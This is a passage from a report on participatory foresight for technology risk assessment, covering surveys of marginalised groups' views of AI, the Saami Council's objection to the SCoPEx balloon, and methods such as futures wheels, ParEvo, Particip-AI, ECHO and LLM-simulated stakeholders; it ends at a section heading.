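Small groups cause the same difficulty in surveys. In a random sample of 742 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would supply about seven respondents, too few for a useful comparison. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a US survey that dealt with this by adding transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial-minority respondents to a nationally representative sample. Haimson and his colleagues asked whether people viewed AI positively, expected to use it, and thought it would improve their lives or work. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the total as 742 and calls the whole survey nationally representative, which is true of only part of the sample.

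Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes towards AI, and transgender people as a whole were also significantly negative. Disabled respondents viewed AI less favourably than nondisabled ones, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. Women were more negative than men. Black respondents were more positive than white respondents, although researchers have documented racial bias in hiring software and in police use of AI. Haimson suggests this may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to AI, and calls for interviews to find out.

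An organiser who had invited one "marginalised" participant to represent all these groups would have missed this difference. It does not seem specific to one sample, since *From tools to thieves* (2025) also reports that non-white participants trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which Black respondents tended to worry more than white respondents about AI increasing discrimination based on health risks. Someone can welcome AI in general and distrust a particular use of it, so a foresight team learns more by asking about the use it is assessing. The queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), for example, objected to generative AI but were more comfortable with its use for support work.

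Recruiting more members of a group does not guarantee variety within it. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of how image generators depict people who are not cisgender, left the words "trans" and "transgender" out of its recruitment material to reach people who do not use those labels. About 15 per cent of the 35 respondents did not identify as trans, so the wording probably helped. But 30 of them were white, 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and all had some familiarity with AI. The organisation Queer in AI checks for such skew by surveying its community. The results in *Queer In AI* (2023) cover ethnicity, disability, career stage, country, and whether people have disclosed their gender or sexual orientation. Organisers who select participants by identity need to know about disclosure too, because publishing a list of participants could out someone.

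Haimson connects the negative views to real failures, such as facial recognition that misclassifies transgender people, but the questions he lists measured opinions and not their causes. Attitudes are not estimates of harm, but a risk assessor can use them to decide where to look and then measure the problem with other methods. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes audits that found stereotyped or constrained depictions of LGBTQ+ people in AI-generated text, images and audio.

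The Advocate reports that the survey grew out of research by Haimson's team into how transgender people understood augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. The researchers had not asked about AI, but participants kept raising it. A questionnaire with a fixed list of concerns would have missed this, so a foresight team should leave time for open conversation before it writes the list.

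Design workshops ask people to invent a future instead of reacting to someone else's. GESDA's *Innovative and participatory futures methods* describes workshops, card games and storytelling that include people who are often left out when others imagine the future. Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt ran such workshops online with young Black adults (*Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults*, 2021), drawing on Afrofuturism, an artistic tradition that puts Black people and cultures at the centre of stories about the future. These workshops provide evidence of what participants hope for and fear, but not of how likely those futures are. GESDA suggests linking workshops to large surveys by turning ideas from the workshops into survey questions.

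### The Saami Council and the SCoPEx balloon

A dispute over a research balloon in northern Sweden shows what an affected group can add to an assessment, and what happens when researchers contact the group too late. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a project of the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch. Shaw and Stock explain in *An Update on SCoPEx* that it would have measured how fine particles behave in the stratosphere. The results could have informed solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The team planned to test its equipment on a first flight from near Kiruna in June 2021 and to release particles on a later one.

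Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Sámi learned of the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, a member of a campaign against geoengineering, rather than from Harvard. The project's opponents were therefore the first to explain it to them.

On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in the four countries where Sámi live, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee of Harvard's SCoPEx project. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), asked for the planned flight to be cancelled. As far as the signatories knew, the project had agreed the flight with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers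 or the Sámi. Harvard had chosen the committee, whose members were almost all US citizens or residents and included nobody from Sweden.

The letter's signatories also challenged how the risk was framed. The Harvard team had argued that no single research project should have to answer whether geoengineering is ethical, who should decide on it, or whether research leads to deployment. The signatories replied that the test flight was part of a larger plan and could not be judged on its own. They feared that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that an uncontrolled end to the particle injections would be dangerous. Even a correct safety assessment of the balloon could have left these objections unaddressed.

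Parts of their objection are open to dispute, and it did not include an estimate of probability. The letter did not settle the factual question of whether research makes deployment more likely. The signatories also demanded full global consensus before any further research, a standard that hardly any technology could meet. But they were right that a team that assesses only the next small step may never assess where those steps lead.

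Within six weeks the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the advisory committee had also called for a postponement and wanted public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there. The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee planned a "listening-based engagement activity", but it never took place. The team suspended its work in August 2023, and Keutsch abandoned the experiment in March 2024. According to Scientific American, he told reporters that it was time for other lines of research. The Council's letter clearly contributed to the flight's cancellation, but whether it helped end the whole project is less certain.

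A former chair of the committee writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that Harvard created the committee when the project was already several years old, so it looked like an afterthought and could not influence the early choices. The committee and the scientists also struggled over which of them should lead the engagement. One of the lead scientists concluded that if they did such a project again, "we won't be open in the same way", so late engagement can make the next project more secretive.

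Earlier contact might not have won the Saami Council's consent, because the Council opposed the technology as well as the procedure. When the project ended, it repeated that efforts should go into cutting emissions instead of technological quick fixes. Earlier contact would at least have revealed this objection before the team booked a launch site. *Dimming the midnight sun?* also explains why Indigenous organisations often refuse at the outset. They have found that "consultation" tends to mean hearing about a decision others have already made, and that projects become much harder to stop once money has gone into them.

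Researchers who wanted to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef got consent from the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer, and their experiment went ahead. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one of two Haida band councils approved an ocean fertilisation experiment, but many Haida people rejected it and felt that the people running it had acted in bad faith. A team that seeks a community's consent therefore has to find out who is entitled to give it, and whether the community agrees on who that is.

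### Pay, access and control

Community organisations can often reach people who would ignore a letter from a ministry. They are most useful when they join early enough to change the team's question. They may pass over members who disagree with their leaders, so a team should work with more than one organisation and also let individuals apply directly. The organisations need money for this work. *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports a recommendation to give them steady core funding, on the grounds that they are part of the infrastructure of democracy.

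Participants need payment too. If a toxicologist receives a fee for a day's work on the oilseed rape and a spray worker receives only lunch, the team shows that it values the toxicologist's knowledge more. A flat fee may not cover one person's lost wages, or may reduce another's welfare benefits, so the organiser should ask each participant beforehand what form of payment suits them.

CORDIS lists childcare, transport and digital training among the support that people may need throughout an exercise, along with regular checks on whether everyone can still take part. Language support can be the largest expense. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* describes interpretation in all 24 official EU languages at the Union's citizens' panels, but even these do not include any Sámi language or the first languages of many migrant workers. A team should therefore decide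 whom it wants to hear from before it chooses its languages.

Participants' control over the results matters as much as their comfort during the meetings. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a Māori project in New Zealand that recorded and annotated 300 hours of Māori-language speech in ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers. The community refused to give the recordings to companies and set up its own rules, the Māori Data Sovereignty Protocols. Its members argued that outsiders with no connection to the language would otherwise shape the language's future, and that any technology built on the data must directly benefit Māori people.

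The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, makes a similar demand for Indigenous control of data. It grew out of two workshops in Hawaii with participants from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They chose to publish essays, artworks, design proposals and a set of shared guidelines rather than a single unified statement, which is a good example of plural reporting. Under the guidelines, developers should start from the needs and customs of a particular community instead of designing one system for everybody.

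A foresight team collects stories and opinions instead of speech data, but it faces similar questions. Participants should know before they start who will own the recordings, whether they can correct or withdraw their words, and whether they will see the report before it is published. The team can easily let participants correct their own statements, but a veto over the whole report is harder to defend because it would let any group suppress findings that other people need. Letting groups publish a dissent alongside the report is a better compromise.

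People may refuse to answer a question, to take part in the exercise, or to accept the technology at all. Haimson argues that developers should be willing to listen if a community says no to AI, and Birhane and colleagues count deliberate abstention as a form of participation. A team should say in advance which refusals it can honour. It can always let people leave without losing their pay, but it usually has no power to stop a technology and should not imply otherwise. If a group stays away, the report should give the group's reasons, and the team should not quietly replace it with people who are easier to recruit. Some groups now set their own terms for taking part. The Saami Council, for example, issued guidelines in October 2023 for its participation in research projects.

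### FITTER-EU and EU-CIEMBLY

Two European projects show how organisers are trying to include vulnerable people. One, FITTER-EU, studies who might lose from the shift to green and digital technology by 2050, covering housing, transport, energy and farming in six countries. *A Participatory Future Scenario-Building Methodology for Europe's Just Transition by Sectors* (Armayones Carranza and Viñé Rius, 2026) describes the project's method, which alternates three rounds of interviews with two rounds of a Delphi survey.

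The interviewers asked each expert who would win and who would lose in the futures under discussion. This simple addition to an expert study produced a specific list of possible losers, including renters who cannot afford renovation costs, seasonal farm workers who may lose their jobs to machines, and people who miss out on subsidies because applications are only accepted online. Such a list is a good guide to whom a team should invite next.

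FITTER-EU learned about vulnerable groups mostly from other people. Every participant needed at least five years of professional or research experience in the sector and a role connected to one of the policies under study. Researchers made up 38 per cent of the sample, the private sector 41 per cent, and civil society and practitioners together 12 per cent. Armayones Carranza and Viñé Rius write that they represented vulnerable groups through practitioners, cooperative members and community organisations. They report a total of 86 experts, the sum of 24 interviewees and 62 survey participants, but 15 people were in both groups, so 71 different people took part.

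The Delphi rules also made it easy to outvote a minority. A statement reached "strong convergence" when at least 75 per cent of responses rated it high or very high. If civil society and practitioners had the same 12 per cent share of the 62 survey participants, they numbered about seven. A statement could have passed comfortably even if all seven had rejected it. Participants could also express dissent in comments and later interviews, and the project used disagreements to distinguish its scenarios. A team that wants to protect small groups could also report each group's ratings separately. Armayones Carranza and Viñé Rius acknowledge that expert judgement may reproduce dominant narratives, and recommend including ordinary citizens in future.

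EU-CIEMBLY is an EU-funded project that aims to make citizens' assemblies work for people who belong to several marginalised groups at once. Its central idea is intersectionality, which means that disadvantages such as poverty, disability and migration status can combine into barriers that none of them creates alone. Lopes, in *EU-CIEMBLY Project*, sets out three pilots on housing, each with a different change to the usual assembly design.

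| Pilot | Date | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Colchester, England | February–March 2026 | Residents help design the assembly and share power over it |
| Cyprus | April–May 2026 | Recruitment and content that take overlapping disadvantages into account |
| Transnational, online | Planned for November 2026 | Separate deliberation among people whom the housing crisis affects deeply |

In Colchester, the affected communities could shape the agenda from the start, which the Sámi had been unable to do. According to *Housing in Europe*, the Colchester assembly brought together 50 residents and students, and the Cypriot assembly 60 residents. The organisers of the transnational assembly invited people to register online and held a four-week online public discussion beforehand. This approach can gather many experiences cheaply, but people in insecure housing may be the least likely to see the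 invitation. Organisers would need help from shelters, tenants' groups and advice centres to reach them.

The pilots can show whether each design is workable and where it causes problems, but they are less suited to showing which design is best, because the place, participants and method all changed from one pilot to the next. A stronger test would randomly assign some of one assembly's recruits to a separate preparatory meeting and the rest to none, then compare how often members of marginalised groups speak and how far their proposals get.

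### When participation becomes a cover

Critics of participation have long worried that powerful organisations use it to make their decisions look fair. A French poster of May 1968 conjugated the verb "to participate" but ended with "they profit". A year later Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process". Birhane and colleagues give an older example from the 1920s, when British officials in colonial Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made foreign rule appear to have local consent.

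*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the criticism to AI under the name "participation-washing". It describes three kinds of participation: work, consultation and justice. People work for AI companies whenever they label images, correct a chatbot or prove to a website that they are human, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to sort some 14 million pictures for ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern image recognition. These workers helped build AI but had no say in its purpose. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask people for consent, let them opt out, and pay them.

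In consultation, designers ask various people for their views during a short project. Sloane and colleagues warn that this can be done for show, especially when rules require a workshop before an official will approve a plan. Participation as justice, in their sense, requires a lasting partnership that benefits both sides and gives affected people a share of control. They doubt that companies can offer this, because companies want products they can sell everywhere and such a partnership depends on one place and its people.

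Most foresight exercises are consultations by this standard, because they last only a few weekends before funding ends. They can still be worth running, and Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations when organisers design them for a particular setting and give marginalised people a real part in the work. But it is misleading to call them partnerships. As a simple safeguard, organisers can publish, before recruitment starts, which parts of the question, the scenarios and the final report participants can change. Organisers should not recruit participants who would be unable to change anything.

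Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, want participation to grow, but with clearer limits. They point out that an invitation never reaches everyone and usually misses the worst-off, people with low literacy, and those without spare time or contacts. They also insist that a panel convened by a private company cannot stand in for democratic politics. This matters most where a decision will bind people who never took part. Six spray workers can tell a government what happens when a nozzle leaks, but they cannot consent to the risk for every other worker, and a panel of 40 cannot consent for a country.

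Community-run projects are the best reply to the critics. Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages, brought together more than 400 people from over 20 countries to improve machine translation. It set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles, so a speaker of a language could also collect data, judge translations or build models. Participants voted on the agenda of their meetings. The project covered 39 African languages and produced 46 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems.

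Birhane and colleagues note that companies with more data and computing power could use Masakhane's open results to build profitable products without giving anything back to the community. The Māori project avoided this risk by restricting access, but it gave up help that outsiders might have offered. A foresight team faces a milder form of the same choice when it publishes. If participants reveal how they get round a harmful system, its owner may read the report and block the workaround, so the team should ask participants which details to leave out.

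## Producing possible futures with a mixed group

After recruiting participants, the team has to decide how much of each scenario the participants will write themselves. Giving them finished scenarios to react to is quick, but it limits them to someone else's ideas of what could happen. If they start from a blank page, some will write about that day's news. Most practical methods fall between these two.

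*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore a new technology. In 21 papers, participants could only rate, rank or comment, and experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of those. In 13 papers, participants could also change the options, and in 22 they helped create the futures. The other three papers involved nobody except their authors.

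The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value. Twelve papers aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures, among them blind people, Iraqi refugees in Australia and the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people of Namibia and Angola. Ten papers mainly tried to anticipate threats, so a team that wants to assess risk has fewer examples to follow than the size of this literature suggests.

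### Scenario writing by survey

The simplest way to collect many futures is to ask many people to write one each. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, recruited 156 residents of EU countries through an online survey company, with 52 in each of three groups: ordinary news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and people who worked in information technology. Each person had to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment. The story had to take place five years ahead in the writer's own society, give its characters motives, and have a plot that led to some harm.

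Participants first read a summary of what the technology could do, where it went wrong and how it was developing, then wrote their stories. Each received £11, and those who wrote the best 10% of stories received £2 more. The researchers judged how creative, specific, believable and plausible the stories were.

The stories described fifty specific harms, which were grouped into ten themes. Nearly every story described some loss of quality in the media, and all three groups wrote about job losses, fake news and polarisation. News consumers wrote the most about personal well-being, including addiction and mental illness, and about no longer knowing what to trust. Content creators went into more detail about the quality of journalism, and often proposed copyright protection when asked for remedies. Technology developers paid more attention to security and to losing control of AI systems, and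 favoured technical fixes.

Stories can also connect harms that a checklist separates. In one news consumer's story, criminals with links to former journalists and newsreaders hacked a radio station. A risk register would normally list job losses and hacking under different headings, so a reader might never consider whether one could lead to the other.

Some of the differences between the groups came from the instructions. In a pilot survey, people had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so in the main survey everyone had to give their main character their own role. Someone who has to write about a newsreader's audience will naturally describe what happens to the audience. The differences are still a good reason to invite all three groups, but they are weak evidence that the groups would disagree about the future if they all answered the same question.

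No participant mentioned the environmental harms of generative AI, which experts often include in their lists of risks. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that the focus on news may have steered people away from the subject. The sample was also uneven, since 106 of the 119 people in the final analysis were white and 84 had a degree. Participants from Poland connected AI disinformation with Russia's war in Ukraine, which suggests that where people live affects what they fear, but there were too few people from each country to compare them properly.

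Before the final analysis, the researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that they suspected AI had written. They removed a third of the news consumers' stories, compared with 21 per cent of the content creators' and 17 per cent of the developers'. A team that wants equal groups in its final analysis should therefore recruit extra lay participants.

To find AI-written stories, the researchers looked for four warning signs: a score of at least 50 per cent from an AI detector, less than 20 minutes spent writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a style that resembled ChatGPT's. They excluded any story with at least two of these signs. In a later survey for *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) contacted 16 people whose stories a detector had rated at least 80 per cent likely to be AI-written, and 14 of them withdrew without arguing.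 AI models have since become much better at writing, so a team that repeats the exercise would do well to have people write in a supervised session, or to talk to them about their stories afterwards.

The later survey also changed the question. It asked participants, all living in the United States, to write about either a good or a bad future with personal chatbots. Of the 106 stories analysed, 47 included benefits to individuals, such as a better work-life balance or help getting through depression. Harms to individuals appeared in 40 stories and harms to society in 26, but only five stories included benefits to society. (Some stories fell into more than one category.) A survey that asked only about harms would have missed the gap between individual and social benefits, though it would have produced a longer list of hazards for the same money.

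Harms appeared in 59 per cent of white participants' stories and 44 per cent of other participants' stories. This is consistent with the US survey by Haimson's team, in which Black respondents viewed AI more positively than white respondents did. But the chatbot sample was too small for firm conclusions about such differences, and Kieslich and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

The number of stories that mention a harm shows how readily people think of it, which may depend mostly on what they have been reading. Neither survey produced probabilities, so someone, such as experts in a Delphi study, still has to judge how likely and how severe each harm is.

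### The futures wheel

A team drawing a futures wheel follows many threads from a single change, whereas a story usually follows one. The team writes the change in the middle of a large sheet of paper and asks what would happen next. The answers, called first-order consequences, form a ring around the centre. The team then asks the same question about each answer to find the second-order consequences, and about each of those to find the third-order ones.

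For the oilseed rape, the change in the middle might be that most farmers grow the weedkiller-tolerant crop. A first-order consequence is that they use one weedkiller instead of several. A second-order consequence is that some weeds become resistant to it. A third-order consequence is that farmers return to older, harsher sprays, and more of the workers who mix them fall ill. On another branch, fields with fewer weeds leave less food for birds, and a village loses its visiting birdwatchers. Nobody needs technical training to take part, and a spray worker may well trace the first branch further than a plant geneticist would.

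Wheels can grow quickly. If a team gives three answers to every question, it will have 39 consequences after three rings (3 + 9 + 27). The chains also become less certain at each step. If every step has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, a chain of three has a probability of 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A third-order consequence is therefore better treated as something to watch for than as a forecast.

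*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) says Hohendanner and colleagues used the wheel to assess AI risks with more than 250 people in six countries. The 2025 paper it cites for this names only Nigeria, Germany and Japan in its title. Either number of countries would suggest that the method works well in different places, but a large turnout isn't evidence that the participants found the right risks.

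Zhou and colleagues tested whether what a team reads before it starts matters. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams to draw wheels about AI companion chatbots. Each team first received a report containing the same number of risks. Five teams, chosen at random, received risks that AI practitioners had thought of in earlier workshops. The other six received risks from a simulation in which an AI model played various stakeholders.

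| Average number of risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from simulated stakeholders' risks |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the simulated list also identified more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 per team, compared with 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5, compared with none). The teams with the practitioners' list identified more risks only in privacy and security (1.5, compared with 1.0). Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a list of familiar risks keeps people thinking about those risks.

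That is plausible, but with five teams on one side and six on the other, one or two talkative teams could account for much of the gap. The researchers counted and classified the risks, but no one judged whether they were plausible or serious. Every team started with a list, so it is impossible to tell whether the simulated list helped people or the practitioners' list held them back. A list written by other chatbot users would have been another useful comparison.

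### What simulated stakeholders can and cannot do

The simulation runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. The program prompts the model to answer in each role, listing others who influence the system or are significantly affected by it. The program adds these to the list of roles, merges near-duplicates and repeats the process for the new roles. For the companion chatbot, this produced roles such as parent, mental health researcher and clinical pharmacist.

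The program then links the roles in a network. In each role, the model reads the risks from the roles that feed into it and writes some of its own. Zhou and colleagues got the best results from a "small-world" network, in which most links run within close-knit groups and a few connect different groups.

Finally, the program ranks the risks according to which roles raised them. One ranking favours roles with many links, and tended to put well-known problems such as privacy leaks at the top. Another favours roles that connect separate groups because they lie on the shortest routes between other roles. This ranking scored highest for novelty, at 3.48 out of 5, about 1.1 points more than a single request to a language model. In the role of product manager, the model raised the risk that the chatbot would not work with existing infrastructure, and in the role of parent, the risk that someone would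 rely on the chatbot so much that their social development suffered. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this second risk, so a risk with a high novelty score is less obvious but not necessarily new.

A more serious limitation is that the novelty scores exclude any risk that the workshop practitioners missed, although the tool's main purpose is to find such risks. The researchers compared the automated lists with 244 risks that 45 practitioners had identified in the workshops, and used only the 108 risks (44 per cent) that matched in the evaluation. The other 136 workshop risks had no match in any of the automated lists.

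A language model playing a spray worker can write a believable sentence about leaking equipment, because people have written about leaking equipment before, but it can't report that the sprayer on a particular farm has leaked since March or that the foreman knows. The Cumbrian farmers' most useful knowledge was local in this way. A model also has no authority to accept or refuse a risk on behalf of the people who would live with it.

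Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that a simulation may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or the experience of marginalised people, and that it may caricature communities because the model learned from texts full of stereotypes. They think nobody should give a regulator simulated answers as evidence of what stakeholders think. They designed the tool to prepare for a workshop with real people, and one of its better uses may be to suggest whom to invite. For example, if the most serious risks keep appearing in the answers of a simulated mental health advocate, the organiser has good reason to look for a mental health advocate to take part.

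### Branching stories with ParEvo

Rick Davies, an evaluation consultant, designed an online method called ParEvo that treats stories a little like species. Participants produce variations, choose some of them and build on those. Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*, describe the procedure:

1. The facilitator writes an opening paragraph.
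2. Each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next, without seeing what the others are writing.
3. Everyone reads all the new paragraphs, chooses one and writes a continuation of it.
4. The group repeats the third step for an agreed number of rounds. If nobody continues a paragraph, that storyline becomes extinct.
5. The participants say which of the surviving storylines they find most and least likely, and which they find most and least desirable.

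By mid-2022 there had been 19 ParEvo exercises, with participants who included school students, UN volunteers and paid members of the public. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge ran two of them, each with eight rounds. The first had 11 places and the second had ten. Few people dropped out, and participants wrote 93 per cent of the expected paragraphs in the first exercise and 96 per cent in the second.

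The centre also used ParEvo to explore possible futures for its own field. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) reports that conflict and rapprochement were a central theme of the stories, and concludes that the field needs ways to resolve conflicts and a clearer idea of what it is trying to achieve. Luke Kemp, a co-author, had started a conflict of this kind with his criticism of the field in *Democratising Risk*.

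Davies and colleagues compare the diversity of the two numbered exercises in several ways:

| Measure | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-round storylines with descendants at the end | 4 | 2 |
| Links between the surviving storylines | 53 | 30 |
| Share of possible pairings that occurred | 61% | 70% |
| Surviving storylines with conflicting judgements | 3 | 4 |

The number of links is higher when storylines separate early. Suppose two storylines each have four paragraphs after the opening. The path between their ends has eight links if they separate immediately, but only two if they share their first three paragraphs. There are also more links when more storylines survive. Exercise 2 ended with nine storylines, and Exercise 1 can't have ended with more than 11, one for each participant. Two extra storylines of eight rounds would add at most 16 links, so they could not explain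 the whole difference of 23.

A pairing occurs when one participant continues another's paragraph. The percentage shows how widely participants combined their ideas with those of others, and it was higher in Exercise 2. The futures in Exercise 1 therefore separated earlier. Davies and colleagues suggest that Exercise 2 was slightly more exploratory, although they add that it is hard to tell. However, they define exploration as developing many disparate storylines, and by that definition the link count suggests that Exercise 1 was more exploratory.

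Judgements conflict when, for example, one participant picks a storyline as the most desirable and another picks it as the least. Two of the three conflicts in Exercise 1 were about desirability, and three of the four in Exercise 2 were about likelihood. A team should separate conflicts about desirability from those about likelihood, because further evidence helps mainly with the latter.

These measures leave out the content of the stories. Two storylines might diverge in the first round and still both end with one company controlling the country's seed, so somebody still has to read them.

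ParEvo's greatest weakness for plural foresight is that a storyline goes extinct unless somebody continues it. If a group of ten includes one spray worker, the other nine may find a paragraph about protective gloves dull and choose the one about a corporate takeover. The facilitator can reduce the damage by including the extinct storylines in the report and asking their writers what would have come next. Switching off the optional leader board, which shows how often others have built on each participant's work, is also safer. Davies and colleagues suspect that it could make the stories more alike, though nobody had tested this. Neither of the Cambridge exercises used the leader board.

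### Asking what happens without the technology

Suppose an AI system for reading medical scans would misdiagnose 20 patients a year but find 50 cancers that doctors miss. If a team asks only what harm the system could do, it will hear about the 20 patients. To hear about the 50 cancers, it also has to ask what would happen without the system. People may then suggest other solutions, such as training more radiologists.

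*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built this comparison into a survey of 295 people in the United States, recruited in equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants read about an imaginary technology that resembled the generative AI of the time, and about a version from five to ten years later with expert-level knowledge. They listed tasks that each could do and chose the one they expected to change most. For that task, they described the benefits of using AI, the harm from misuse and the harm if the AI worked badly. They then described the harms and benefits of never developing AI for the task. Finally, they decided whether developers should go ahead. The survey typically took about 25 minutes.

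The researchers did not want to assume that a technology will arrive whatever anyone thinks of it, so they also asked about the effects of not developing each use. Overall, 83 per cent of participants said that developers should go ahead. The best predictor of this answer was how much harm a participant expected from *not* developing the use, which had a coefficient of 0.27 on a scale that makes the ratings comparable. The benefits of not developing it came next, at −0.20, followed by the benefits of developing it, at 0.16. The two harms of developing it had coefficients of −0.08 and −0.12, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The results suggest that a team asking only about the harms of developing each use, as many risk assessors do, would have had little idea what these participants would conclude.

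This does not prove that the harm of going without AI caused the verdicts. People may have decided first and then given ratings to match, and their answers did tend to follow their general attitudes to AI. The questions about not developing the use also came immediately before the verdict, and Mun and colleagues accept that this order may have affected the answers. A team could test this by reversing the order for half of the participants.

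In their written answers, participants gave reasons that a verdict alone leaves out. About 17 per cent saw no harm in doing without the use they had chosen. As benefits of doing without it, 26 per cent mentioned less dependence on technology, 21 per cent learning skills and knowledge, and 18 per cent job security. Two people who considered AI-assisted transport both expected that some passengers would find it harder to get around without it. One wanted it developed because those passengers would otherwise miss out on greater independence. The other opposed it and pointed to the human workers who would keep their jobs. A report that gave only the vote would have shown that they disagreed about developing it, but not that they agreed about the passengers.

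The percentages are approximate. The researchers worked out the categories by reading about a quarter of the responses, then used the language model GPT-4 to sort the rest. Its agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to very good, depending on the question. The 83 per cent also refers to uses that people thought of themselves, so it does not show how they would vote on a product that a company chose.

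As in the news survey, participants seldom mentioned environmental harm. They also said little about the people who label data for AI companies, often for low pay. They did raise distrust in institutions, which expert lists cover less. Both kinds of list are likely to have gaps, which a team can fill by showing participants an expert list after they have written their own. Showing it earlier could narrow their ideas, as Zhou and colleagues suspected had happened in the teams with the practitioners' list.

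### Starting from a known flaw with ECHO

Developers sometimes know how a system might go wrong but not whom it would hurt. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, developed a method for this situation. It starts from five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system:

- The training data leave out part of the population.
- The system relies on a poor stand-in for what it should measure.
- The design of the model causes more errors for some groups than for others.
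- The developers test it on unrepresentative data.
- People use it in a setting or a way that its designers did not intend.

The researchers applied each of the five biases to two fields, disease diagnosis and hiring, and considered four stakeholders in each. For hiring, these were an applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. This produced 40 vignettes (short imaginary cases), each ending with a question about which harms the stakeholder might suffer.

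At two European universities, 251 students attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each then read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list that included lost opportunities and violations of privacy. On average, 12 or 13 students judged each vignette, and GPT-4 judged every vignette. The researchers put the answers into a table for each field, with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias. They found that the harms people associated with a bias depended on the context. A developer can use such a table to trace an expected harm back to a decision about data, design or testing while that decision is still easy to change.

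The fixed list makes the answers easy to compare but prevents participants from adding other harms. Tantalaki and colleagues also left out harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage and worsening institutional inequality, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. The exercise therefore could not have shown whether students were worried about environmental damage. Most of the students were between 18 and 25 and studied science or technology, mainly computer science. The table shows what they expected to happen to patients and job applicants, who might have answered differently.

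The researchers' summary of the answers also hides minority views. The short version of each table normally includes a harm only if at least half of the judges chose it. If seven out of 13 choose lost opportunities and six choose loss of privacy, only lost opportunities will appear. Tantalaki and colleagues also produced a longer version with the number of votes for every harm, which is the better one to publish in a plural exercise. Putting GPT-4's votes in a separate column would make it clearer still.

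### Choosing a method

These methods work well together, as long as people write down their own ideas before they see anyone else's. For the oilseed rape, a team could collect short stories from spray workers, beekeepers and seed growers, then have mixed groups draw futures wheels from the most surprising ones. The team could then introduce an expert list and allow time to discuss what it leaves out. If the budget covers only one method, the choice depends on what the team most needs to learn.

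| What the team needs | Method | What participants do | Scale of the trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts from people in different roles | Scenario writing by survey | Write a short story about a possible future | 119 and 106 usable stories | Some people let AI write the story |
| Indirect consequences | Futures wheel | Ask "what happens next?" three times | 11 teams of three or four | Long chains are speculative |
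| Storylines that combine several people's ideas | ParEvo | Continue one another's paragraphs | 10 or 11 people, eight rounds | Unpopular storylines die out |
| A verdict on a particular use, with reasons for and against | Particip-AI | Compare developing the use with doing without it | 295 people, about 25 minutes each | The order of the questions may affect the verdict |
| The likely victims of a known flaw | ECHO | Choose harms from a list for short imaginary cases | 251 people, two cases each | Harms missing from the list cannot appear |
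| Prompts for a workshop and ideas about whom to invite | Simulated stakeholders | Discuss and extend the simulated list | One use of AI, companion chatbots | The model has no experience of its own and no right to speak for anyone |

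## Deliberating on the futures and comparing options

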